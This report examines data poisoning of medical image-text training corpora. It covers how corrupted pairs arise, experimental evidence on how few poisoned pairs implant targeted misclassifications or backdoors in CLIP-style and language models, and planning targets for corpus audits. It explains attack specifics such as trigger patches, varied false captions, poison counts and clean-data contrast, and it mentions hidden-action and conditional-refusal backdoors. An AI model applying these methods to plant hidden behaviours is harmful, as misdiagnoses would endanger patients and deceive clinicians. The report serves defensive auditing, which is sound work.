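# Data poisoning of medical vision-language training corpora: how few corrupted pairs matter and how to check for them

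## What a medical image-text corpus is and how corrupted pairs enter it

A medical vision-language model processes medical images and text together. Given a chest X-ray, it may classify the image by diagnosis, find similar cases, answer a question about it or draft the radiologist's report. It learns to do this from a corpus of thousands or millions of image-text pairs, each of which joins one medical image to a report, a caption or a question with its answer. Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering some of those pairs to change how the trained model behaves. Pairs can also be corrupted by accident, as when a clerk files a report under another patient's name. The term "corrupted pair" covers both cases, while "poisoned pair" covers only the deliberate one.

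### Three kinds of corpus

Hospitals are the obvious source of medical image-text pairs, since radiologists write a report on nearly every scan. In *ReXGradient-160K*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) released 160,000 chest X-ray studies with their reports, from 109,487 patients at 79 sites in three US health systems. A study is one examination and can include several images, so the collection has 273,004 images. The reports' findings sections average only about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is little text to check. Similar corpora now exist for other types of scan. *BrainTRACE* (2026), for example, draws on MR-RATE, a public collection of 98,334 MRI studies with clinical reports.

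Scientific journals offer far more pairs, though looser ones, because every figure has a caption. In November 2026, Yang, Sun and colleagues described Loom52M, a corpus of 52.4 million pairs, in *BioLoom*. They started from the archive that *BIOMEDICA* (2025) introduced, which has 24,076,288 figure-caption pairs from about five million articles. In Loom52M, 13.1 million pairs are whole figures with their original captions. The other 39.3 million, three quarters of the corpus, are single panels cut out of those figures, and a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the text for them.

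Question-and-answer corpora teach a model to respond to requests about an image. ThoughtMed-1M, from September 2026, has 1,018,472 question-and-answer pairs. Hou, Xie and colleagues built it from 227,229 images and the accompanying discussion on Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and figure1.com, where clinicians discuss cases (*A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition*, 2026). They had ChatGPT 5.2 write the questions and answers. They have put the corpus's release on hold while they settle permissions with the two sites. Clinicians have also written such sets by hand, but *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) notes that these remain small because expert checking does not scale.

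### How a model learns from the pairs

Most models that match images with text begin with contrastive pretraining. Take a batch of four pairs: a film with pneumonia, one with an enlarged heart, one with a collapsed lung and one clear chest, each with its report. One network turns each film into a list of numbers, $v_i$, and another turns each report into a list $t_i$ of the same length. Comparing every film with every report gives sixteen similarity scores. Four belong to true pairs and twelve to mismatches, and training raises the four and lowers the twelve. Yang and colleagues give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

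$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image to text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. A mirror-image formula runs from text to image, and the full loss is the average of the two. Real batches are much bigger than four; Yang and colleagues used 1,536.

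Suppose, for illustration, that $\tau$ is 0.1 and that the pneumonia film scores 0.8 with its own report and 0.2 with each of the other three. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.993, and the film contributes a loss of about 0.007. If a filing error swaps the pneumonia report with the clear-chest one, the film scores only 0.2 with the report now attached, the fraction drops to 0.0025, and the loss rises to about 6. The formula treats the attached text as the right answer whether or not it is true, and the pairs that least fit what the model has learned so far produce the largest losses.

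The model can reduce such a loss by moving the film's numbers towards the report's, the report's towards the film's, or both, as Carlini and Terzis (2021) explain in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Corrupted pairs can therefore change the half of the model that handles images, the half that handles text, or both.

Models that write reports or answer questions go through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower data. The model receives an image and usually a question, and predicts the reference text one token at a time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token. Hou and colleagues trained Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on medical text, then on older sets of short questions and answers, then on ThoughtMed-1M. Finally, they scored groups of candidate answers and adjusted the model towards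 the better ones. For report writing, the reference text is often the findings section of a real report, as in the Vietnamese brain-scan corpus of *ViBMR* (2026). Because every word of that text is a training target, the model learns to write even a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate report, though that sentence might hardly change the similarity score of the whole report.

### Targeted poisoning, backdoors and how to measure them

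Suppose an attacker wants a model to label pneumonia as normal. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses one input in advance, such as a particular patient's film, and plants pairs that make the model misclassify only that film. The target can also be a topic, such as one drug. In a backdoor attack, the planted pairs make the model misclassify any film that carries a trigger, such as a small white square in a corner, while it classifies all other films as before. The trigger can also be a phrase in the text.

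The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. If a tester adds the square to 200 films with pneumonia and the model calls 180 of them normal, the rate is 90%. The rate must be compared with a baseline, because a model that misses 15% of pneumonias without any attack would still score 15%. With targeted poisoning there is only one film to test, so researchers repeat the training. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many misread their chosen image. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. None of Carlini and Terzis's poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy, so a good score on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that a corpus was clean.

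Two other attacks resemble data poisoning but leave the training data alone. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in the image or text given to the model at the time of use. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, put such instructions into images of cancers, some of them too faint or too small for a person to notice. GPT-4o, now an old model, missed 22% of the lesions without the hidden text and 89% with it. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants false entries in a database that the model consults before it answers. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, did this with contradictory images and reports and cut the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 27.66%. Neither attack changes the model, so the behaviour stops once the doctored image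 or false entries are removed. Poisoned training data affects the model's parameters, and that effect remains after the corrupted pairs are deleted. Auditing a training corpus does not protect against prompt injection or retrieval poisoning.

### Where corrupted pairs get in

Image-text pairs from journals and websites can be corrupted before anyone collects them for a corpus. Anyone who can get a preprint, article or case report online can pair any image with any text, and nobody reads five million articles one by one. Hou and colleagues also collected the first 20 comments under each figure1.com post, so some of the text came from people other than the original poster. An honest author can also create a corrupted pair by putting the wrong caption under a figure.

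Researchers disagree about how likely an attack is at this stage. Carlini and Terzis argue that the chance of at least one adversary is high when builders scrape pairs from the internet without human review. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, expected such poisoning to be hard in practice, because well-known companies with established procedures train the large base models on data from many sources. They worried more about a third party downloading a finished model, tampering with it and uploading it again (no corpus check would catch that). Their reasoning applies less well to medical corpora today, because university-led groups assembled both Loom52M and ThoughtMed-1M from public material.

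Hospitals usually store reports and images in separate systems, so someone has to match them. The Munich team behind *RadPRISM* (2026) imported the reports of 371,146 examinations from the radiology information system, then queried the image archive for the matching files. In Vietnam, the builders of ViBMR had to extract reports from PDFs before aligning them with scans. A wrong examination number, or a list shifted by one row, can pair a patient's images with someone else's report. A person with access could do the same on purpose. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, name radiology technicians, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those whose ordinary duties give them enough access. Even careful users have to choose which report to keep for a study. The Stanford collection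 CheXpert Plus has 223,460 report rows for 187,711 studies, and *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) kept the first report in each study folder whose findings section passed a set of rules. If that report was a draft that a senior radiologist later corrected, the rule keeps the error.

De-identification, which removes details that could reveal who a patient is, rewrites the whole collection at once. For ReXGradient-160K, Zhang and colleagues replaced names, altered identity numbers and moved dates by up to a year, using the same shift for all of a patient's studies. They also converted the images to a new format, inverted those stored as negatives and shrank them to a quarter of their original dimensions. Whoever runs the scripts, or a bug in them, could alter any pair. If two patients end up with the same identity number, they look like one patient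 whose disease comes and goes. If date shifts are inconsistent, a report that compares today's film with last week's would have them in the wrong order. Once the original numbers are gone, an outside user cannot look up the true record.

Translation gives another person the chance to corrupt a pair. PadChest-GR, a Spanish collection, has its report sentences in both Spanish and English. A translator, or whoever sets up the translation software, could turn "sin derrame" (no fluid around the lung) into a report of fluid by dropping "sin", and nobody could tell from the result whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

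Many corpora also carry diagnostic labels, which a program extracts from the reports. Of the 592,580 X-rays used to train the model in *CXR-LLaVA*, 374,881 came from datasets with labels instead of free-text reports. The maintainer of the extraction program can change thousands of labels by editing one rule, and a badly written rule for "cannot exclude pneumonia" would have a similar effect. Label errors spread furthest in unpaired training, which matches an image with any text that carries the same diagnostic label. Outside annotators hired to add labels or rank answers can corrupt fewer pairs, since each handles only a share of them. If an annotator favours one answer, the resulting errors look much the same whether the cause is fatigue, poor instructions or a bribe.

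Synthetic text is written by a language model, so whoever chooses the model and its instructions can influence the content. The model can also accidentally describe something that the image does not show, and because the same model works through the whole corpus, it may repeat one mistake many times. Before their large production run, Hou and colleagues had ten radiology clinicians score 194 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT 5.2 had written from 20 cases. The average score was 8.05 out of 10. A second model then revised each pair, and three other models had to approve it unanimously. One of the three was ChatGPT 5.2 itself, so the vote was not fully independent. Hou and colleagues also kept only the first frame of each image series, while the case notes describe the whole scan, so the notes can mention findings that the frame does not show. Their instructions forbade the model to use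 any description that did not match the image it was given. If the model used one anyway, the mismatched pair would enter the corpus only if it also passed the revision and the vote.

Partner hospitals carry out all of these steps before sharing their data, so whoever merges the data sees only the finished contribution. A partner could alter pairs without the others seeing it happen. The most common accident is duplication. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis* found that some images in a hospital dataset were already in the public COVIDx collection, and traced the overlap to one hospital that had shared its data by two routes. Duplicates are harder to rule out when patient ID numbers are missing. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, which combined four public datasets, could not guarantee that training and validation images came from different patients.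 A duplicated corrupted pair counts twice in training, and overlap between training and test patients inflates a model's test results.

### Accidents and attacks on record

The clearest measurement of accidental mislabeling concerns enlarged hearts. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection of chest X-rays with 227,835 reports. By design, 1,080 of the studies showed an enlarged heart, but the labels distributed with the corpus marked only 14 of those as positive.

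The extraction programs did not cause most of the 1,066 misses. Only 55 came from reports that explicitly denied an enlarged heart, while 979 carried the label "No Finding" and 32 came from reports that described other abnormalities but didn't mention the heart. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues suggest that radiologists in acute care address the urgent question and don't mention a heart that has been large for years. Part of the gap also comes from their counting rule, which treated any finding the report did not mention as absent. Because they built the sample to be half positive, it can't be used to estimate how often "No Finding" is wrong across the whole corpus. The problem also varies by finding. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.011 for enlarged hearts and 0.319 for fluid around the lung.

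These reports omit findings rather than misstate them, but a contrastive model trained on them still learns to match films of large hearts with text that describes an unremarkable chest. Synthetic text can repeat the omissions. The questions in *ReXVQA* (2025) come from reports alone, so a finding that the radiologist left out cannot appear in the answers. A smaller check suggests that labels are unreliable too. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Some of that disagreement is normal, because some films are hard to interpret.

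As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately poisoning a medical image-text training corpus outside an experiment. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attack scenarios for health care but state that all are projections, not documented incidents. They did not set out to search for incidents, though, and they estimate from expert judgement that a poisoned system would commonly run for 6 to 12 months before anyone noticed. If that estimate is roughly right, the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no such poisoning has happened.

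The closest real case involved only text. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that in early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and spread it through two blog posts and two preprints. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were treating it as real within weeks. It is unclear whether the chatbots learned it in training or found it by live search. At least part of the effect was probably retrieval, since weeks is fast for retraining and Perplexity searches the web to answer. What happened later matters more for anyone who builds a corpus from journals. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of the fake preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the journal retracted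 the paper only after reporters from *Nature* contacted it.

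## Deciding how few corrupted pairs to worry about

Nobody can read every pair in a corpus of millions, so whoever designs a check must decide the smallest number of corrupted pairs it has to find. That number greatly affects how much work the check takes. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen pairs will almost certainly find an error that affects 1% of the corpus, but will almost certainly miss three bad pairs among three million. The largest experiments on how few corrupted examples are enough to affect a model used general models, trained on everyday photographs or on text alone. Their results conflict in places, mostly over whether to count the corrupted examples or measure them as a percentage of the corpus.

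### Three pairs among three million

The low numbers start with Carlini and Terzis, who trained models similar to CLIP (OpenAI's 2021 contrastive model) on two sets of captioned internet images, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and part of YFCC (15 million pairs). For the targeted attack, they randomly picked an image and one of 1,000 possible labels that was wrong for it, then added pairs that joined the image to captions about that label. With three such pairs among the 3 million, 40% of the trained models gave the image that label, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing. An earlier attack on semi-supervised training, which mixes labelled and unlabelled images, had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a thousand times the proportion used here.

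In the larger collection, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time, half the rate in the smaller collection. The percentage of poisoned pairs was the same in both experiments, 0.0001%, and the count was five times higher in the larger one, so the result fits poorly with a simple rule based on either. Some of the gap may be luck, since each figure comes from 32 models and the difference is about 13 successes against 6. The two collections also differ in more than size.

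Contrastive training can match a poisoned pair by moving the text's representation instead of the image's, so the attack needs varied captions. Suppose an attacker repeatedly pairs one pneumonia film with the same false report, "clear lungs". If training moved only the report's representation, the model would misrepresent that sentence but could still recognise the film as pneumonia. If the film appeared with ten differently worded normal reports, moving the film's single representation would be easier than moving all ten text representations. Carlini and Terzis therefore used a range of captions that all named the wrong label. For a defender, an image that appears with several different texts is worth checking, even when each text reads well.

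Backdoors took more pairs, presumably because the model has to learn to respond to the trigger on any image rather than memorise one image. Carlini and Terzis tried 15, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs among the 3 million. With 300, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked about half the time. Earlier backdoors in ordinary classifiers, where the false examples carried plausible labels, had needed about 1% of the data on average. Even when a backdoor affected the model's own matching of images to text, it sometimes didn't affect a simple classifier trained on the model's image representations.

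Later work on CLIP has stayed in this range. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed only the texts and succeeded against chosen images in up to 95.83% of trials. They discuss attacks that use 30 poisoned texts per class in a corpus of a million pairs, about 0.003%.

### Does a bigger corpus dilute the poison?

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned pairs, adding clean pairs protects a corpus. Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed and changing the number of clean ones. Training on more than 3 million pairs would have cost too much, so they shrank the corpus. Instead of the attack success rate, they used a steadier measure, which was how much more similarly the model represented two unrelated images when both carried the trigger. Ordinary pairs of images had a similarity of about 0.1, while images with the trigger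 reached 0.78 in a model trained on 0.01% poisoned data. Each data point came from eight trained models.

With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor's strength did not visibly change as the training set grew from 50,000 examples to 3 million, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, the backdoor was as strong as with 300 up to a million examples, but weaker at two and three million.

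The number of poisoned pairs mattered far more than their percentage, but only up to a limit that depended on the size of the corpus. The test ended before 300 pairs stopped working, so their limit is unknown. A rough estimate assumes that the attack fails below a fixed percentage. The 75 pairs began to fail somewhere between 0.0075% and 0.00375% of the data, so 300 would begin to fail in a corpus of between 4 and 8 million pairs. An attacker would then need roughly 2,000 to 4,000 poisoned pairs in a corpus of 52.4 million, such as Loom52M. If only the count matters, 300 would still be enough. Carlini and Terzis did not train on a corpus that large with a fixed count, so their data don't show which is right, and a cautious defender should plan for 300.

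Larger models were easier to backdoor. In the same series of tests, an image model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Current medical models are much larger than that.

Researchers often quote these results as percentages. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts the amount an attacker needs at 0.01% for backdoors and 0.0001% for targeted attacks. Those figures describe a corpus of about 3 million pairs and transfer poorly to corpora of other sizes. In ReXGradient-160K, 0.01% would be 16 studies, and in Loom52M it would be 5,240 pairs. Using the same percentage for both would set a very strict target for the small corpus and possibly a much too lenient one for the large corpus.

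### 250 documents in a language model

The strongest evidence for counting poisoned samples, rather than measuring their share of the corpus, comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. The crude backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise.

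The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. Souly and colleagues then taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model a different backdoor, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

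Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They also trained the switch-to-German backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo, where it worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

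The "near" in the title is accurate, because size did have a small effect in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. Solving for $k$ at a fixed success rate $S$ gives

$$k = \frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/S)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

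The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has little effect on $k$, the number of poisoned examples needed. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $k$ by about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The fitted curve predicts this increase better than it predicts $k$ itself. For the smallest dataset, it predicts 80% success with about 32 poisoned examples, but the real runs needed 50 to 90. The team also warns that other equations could fit the same data.

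Training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90. The backdoor faded almost completely when all the poisoned examples came first and a long run of clean ones followed. Further fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour also weakened it sharply, but the researchers could write those examples only because they knew what the backdoor did.

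### Where counting fails

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a behavior that is harder to teach a model than producing gibberish. They poisoned only the first stage of training, fine-tuned each model on clean data to make it a software agent, and measured whether the agent would still take a harmful action when it met the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, or about half a million documents, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. With a different kind of trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

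These results don't support returning to the percentage rule. Hu and colleagues ran most of their low-dose tests only once, and the results vary too much to separate the effect of the number of corrupted examples from that of their share of the data. The study does show that the figure of 250 applies to implanting one simple behaviour, measured before any clean fine-tuning.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter text model 161 times to add a hidden action to its normal work, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples were almost half of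 the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples therefore decided the outcome, as it had for Souly and colleagues, but about ten times as many were needed. Near the threshold, results varied by chance, and in four runs with identical data the backdoor worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time.

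The share of poisoned examples did affect how easy the backdoor was to detect in that experiment. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually began to fire on inputs without the trigger, where an ordinary test could catch it. Of the 36 installed backdoors with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 stayed inactive on nearly all ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of the 27 with more poisoned examples than clean ones.

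Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They added a white corner patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all as 7, and included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier classified only 9.8% of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

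In the first training set, every 0 had a patch and the label 7, so the classifier could link that label to the digit's shape instead of the patch. Once clean zeros were added, only the patch predicted the false label. Language models behaved similarly. In one test, 600 poisoned examples produced the unwanted behaviour in at most 10% of answers, and adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, since 100 in a training set of the same total size gave only 7.7%. Clean data that closely resembled the poisoned data had the strongest effect.

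Merged hospital data could supply that contrast. If every pneumonia film from one hospital carries the same corner mark and a false normal report, a model trained on that hospital alone might learn that its pneumonias look normal, with or without the mark. If correctly reported, unmarked pneumonias from five other hospitals are added, the mark becomes the best predictor of a false report. This is an extrapolation, since Clarke and colleagues did not test X-rays, but it is still a good reason not to declare a partner's data safe because a model trained on it alone behaved well.

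Percentages do matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at how much worse a language model becomes at ordinary text when a growing share of its training data is corrupted. They measured the relative rise in perplexity, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and found that it roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

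where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the runs. They also proved that in a smooth, well-behaved training problem $a$ would normally be 2, so that halving the corruption would cut the damage to a quarter. The real runs gave values that were not whole numbers and that shifted with model size and training time, so there is no single safe percentage to copy. But the percentage is the right unit here. Scattered filing mistakes and missing findings do this sort of damage, and a hospital group that mainly worries about accidents should set its target as an error rate.

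### From text and photographs to medical pairs

A count of poisoned documents does not convert directly into a count of image-text pairs, because the two differ in length and in how often training repeats them. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the findings sections in ReXGradient-160K average about 32, so 250 of those documents contain as many tokens as some 13,000 findings sections. Carlini and Terzis went through their data 30 times, so the model processed each of the three poisoned pairs 30 times, whereas the fine-tuned language models processed each example once. Training a medical model for many passes gives every poisoned pair extra weight, and showing rare diseases more often to balance the corpus does the same for any poisoned pairs among those cases.

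For a contrastive model that matches X-rays with reports, Carlini and Terzis's results are more relevant because the training method is the same. A model that writes reports or answers questions trains much as a text model does, so the fine-tuning results from text models are more relevant, although none of them included images. For both kinds of model, adding clean data is probably a weak defence against a backdoor, and larger models probably need no more poisoned examples than smaller ones, and sometimes fewer. The exact thresholds probably do not carry over. X-rays resemble one another far more than photographs of dogs and basketballs do, which could make a false pair easier or harder to learn, and only experiments on medical models can show which.

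Preparing the corpus can also multiply corrupted pairs. Loom52M has three single-panel pairs for every whole-figure pair, so one poisoned figure could produce four corrupted pairs if the language model that wrote the panel texts repeated the false caption. 75 poisoned figures would then produce 300 corrupted pairs. A target for such a corpus should count the original figures or reports as well as the pairs made from them.

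### Planning targets

Fine-tuning sets need their own target because they are often small. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives the lowest counts, for text models fine-tuned on about 550 examples (inferred from its percentages). A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the backdoor half the time with 19 poisoned examples (3.5%) and more than 90% of the time with 23 (4.2%). A model with 7 billion learned it half the time with less than 1% poisoned, or about five examples. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) used far more, putting backdoors into CLIP models by fine-tuning them on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. That number was chosen for the experiment, and fewer might have worked.

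A target of 1% is therefore sensible for a set of a few thousand pairs but too loose for a large one. In ThoughtMed-1M, it would allow more than 10,000 poisoned pairs, yet 50 to 90 examples were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo. For sets of more than 5,000 pairs, a fixed target of 50 poisoned pairs is stricter than 1% and fits the evidence better.

The targets below are amounts that worked in experiments, or close to them, not proven minimums. An attacker who accepts a lower chance of success can use fewer pairs. The few-pair target differs from the rest because a random sample of practical size will almost certainly miss three pairs among millions. A team that worries about targeted poisoning therefore needs an automated check of every pair.

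| Planning target | Attack it represents | Evidence | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pairs (3 to 15) | Targeted poisoning of one chosen image | Carlini and Terzis: 3 among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, 15 among 15 million 20% | Any contrastive corpus, with checks that cover every pair |
| About 75 pairs | Backdoor with an image trigger in a corpus of up to a million pairs | Carlini and Terzis: as strong as 300 pairs up to a million examples, weaker at two million | Most hospital corpora |
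| About 300 pairs | The same backdoor in a corpus of several million pairs | Carlini and Terzis: about 50% success among 3 million. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents in text models | Large journal and web corpora, counting source figures as well as pairs |
| 1% of a fine-tuning set, or 50 pairs if that is fewer | Backdoor added during fine-tuning | Souly and colleagues: 50 to 90 examples in sets of 1,000 to 100,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*: half success below 1% in the larger model | Question-and-answer and report-writing sets |

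## What experiments on medical models have shown

These planning targets come from experiments on everyday photographs or on text. Researchers have also attacked medical image-text models, and several report success rates above 90%. But in most of their experiments, the attacker both altered the data and ran the training. Someone who slips false pairs into a hospital's corpus can't control the training if the hospital trains the model itself. The experiments also used far more corrupted pairs than the three in Carlini and Terzis's experiment, or reported the amount inconsistently. They are better evidence that medical models can learn a backdoor than of how few pairs it takes.

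### How one wrong label spreads in unpaired training

Jin and colleagues attacked MedCLIP, a contrastive model for chest X-rays. Its training is unpaired, meaning that an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" can be matched with any report labelled "pneumonia". This lets the model use the many medical collections that have images and labels but no reports.

In each batch, MedCLIP compares the labels of every image with the labels of every text. If each row of $I$ lists one image's labels and each row of $T$ lists one text's labels, the matrix of label similarities is

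$$SM = \frac{I\,T^{\top}}{\lVert I\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}$$

An entry is 1 when image and text have identical labels and 0 when they have none in common. Training turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the contrastive losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(SM_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(SM_{ik})}$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss for treating text $j$ as the right match for image $i$. A larger weight makes training pull that image harder towards that text.

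Take a batch of four films, two with pneumonia and two normal, and four reports in the same order. Suppose someone labels the second pneumonia film as normal. The label similarities, with films as rows and reports as columns, change like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights in the second row change from 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13 to 0.13, 0.13, 0.37 and 0.37. One wrong label has given the film two false matches and weakened both true ones, whereas a wrong report in ordinary contrastive training would have given it one false match. In a batch of 32 films, half of them normal, the mislabelled film would have 16 false matches, and the next batch would bring other normal reports. Jin and colleagues call this effect BadMatch. The same thing happens whether an attacker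 flips the label or a program misreads a report.

Labels are the first thing to check in a corpus for unpaired training, because a single wrong label on an image affects its match with every text in the batch. A report filed under the wrong patient does little harm if both patients have the same labels.

Jin and colleagues also varied the batch size. With one image per batch the attack mostly failed, with four it succeeded almost every time, and larger batches made no difference. With one image and one text, the fraction inside the contrastive loss is always 1 and the loss is always 0, so the model learns nothing in this stage of training. This is a simpler explanation for the failure than the one Jin and colleagues give, which is the lack of other texts to match. Because the attack already succeeded almost every time with four images, the test can't show whether larger batches make a wrong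 label more harmful.

### What the MedCLIP attack achieved

For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned MedCLIP on part of the MIMIC-CXR collection after adding a trigger and a false label to some of the films. One trigger was a small square patch covering about 2% of the image, and the other was an almost invisible change in the image's frequency components, spread over the whole film. The team then tested the models on two other collections, COVIDx, which has films with and without COVID-19, and a set from the RSNA pneumonia-detection challenge, which had 200 films with pneumonia and 200 without. They used two kinds of image network and repeated each run five times.

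They also tested a stronger version in which the attacker, before the poisoning, trains the image network with a modified loss that pushes its representations of triggered films away from those of clean ones. This requires control of the training code, so it fits someone who tampers with a downloaded model. Someone who can only add pairs to a corpus could achieve only the results in the second column below. The ranges cover the two image networks.

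| Test set and trigger | Attack success, mislabelled data alone | Clean accuracy, mislabelled data alone | Attack success with modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, patch | 98% | 75% to 79% | 99% |
| COVIDx, frequency change | 91% to 100% | 64% to 74% | 99% to 100% |
| RSNA, patch | 34% to 51% | 74% to 76% | 47% to 63% |
| RSNA, frequency change | 92% to almost 100% | 66% to 67% | 99% to 100% |

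These success rates need a baseline, because both tests have only two possible answers. Suppose the attacker wants "no pneumonia", but the patch has no effect and the model gets 75% of the RSNA films right, with its errors split evenly between the two classes. It would still answer "no pneumonia" for half of the 400 films, so a test that added the patch to all of them would record a 50% attack success rate without any backdoor. A test on only the 200 films with pneumonia would record 25%. Jin and colleagues don't give the rate for an unpoisoned MedCLIP, so their 34% to 51% could mean a weak backdoor or none.

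Ordinary errors of this kind can't explain the rates above 90%. But a trigger can mislead a model that has never trained on it by changing the picture. Only a test of the unpoisoned model on the same triggered films would rule out that explanation. It is also hard to tell how well the attack stayed hidden without that model's accuracy on clean films. On COVIDx, one of the two networks scored 79% on clean films after the patch attack but 64% after the frequency attack. If the frequency attack caused that gap, a routine accuracy test would probably have exposed the attack.

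In a further experiment, the team applied only the modified training and aimed to cause any wrong answer. On a ten-class MIMIC-CXR test, accuracy on clean films barely changed, from 55% to 54%. It fell to 21% on films with the patch and to 13%, close to chance, on films with the frequency change.

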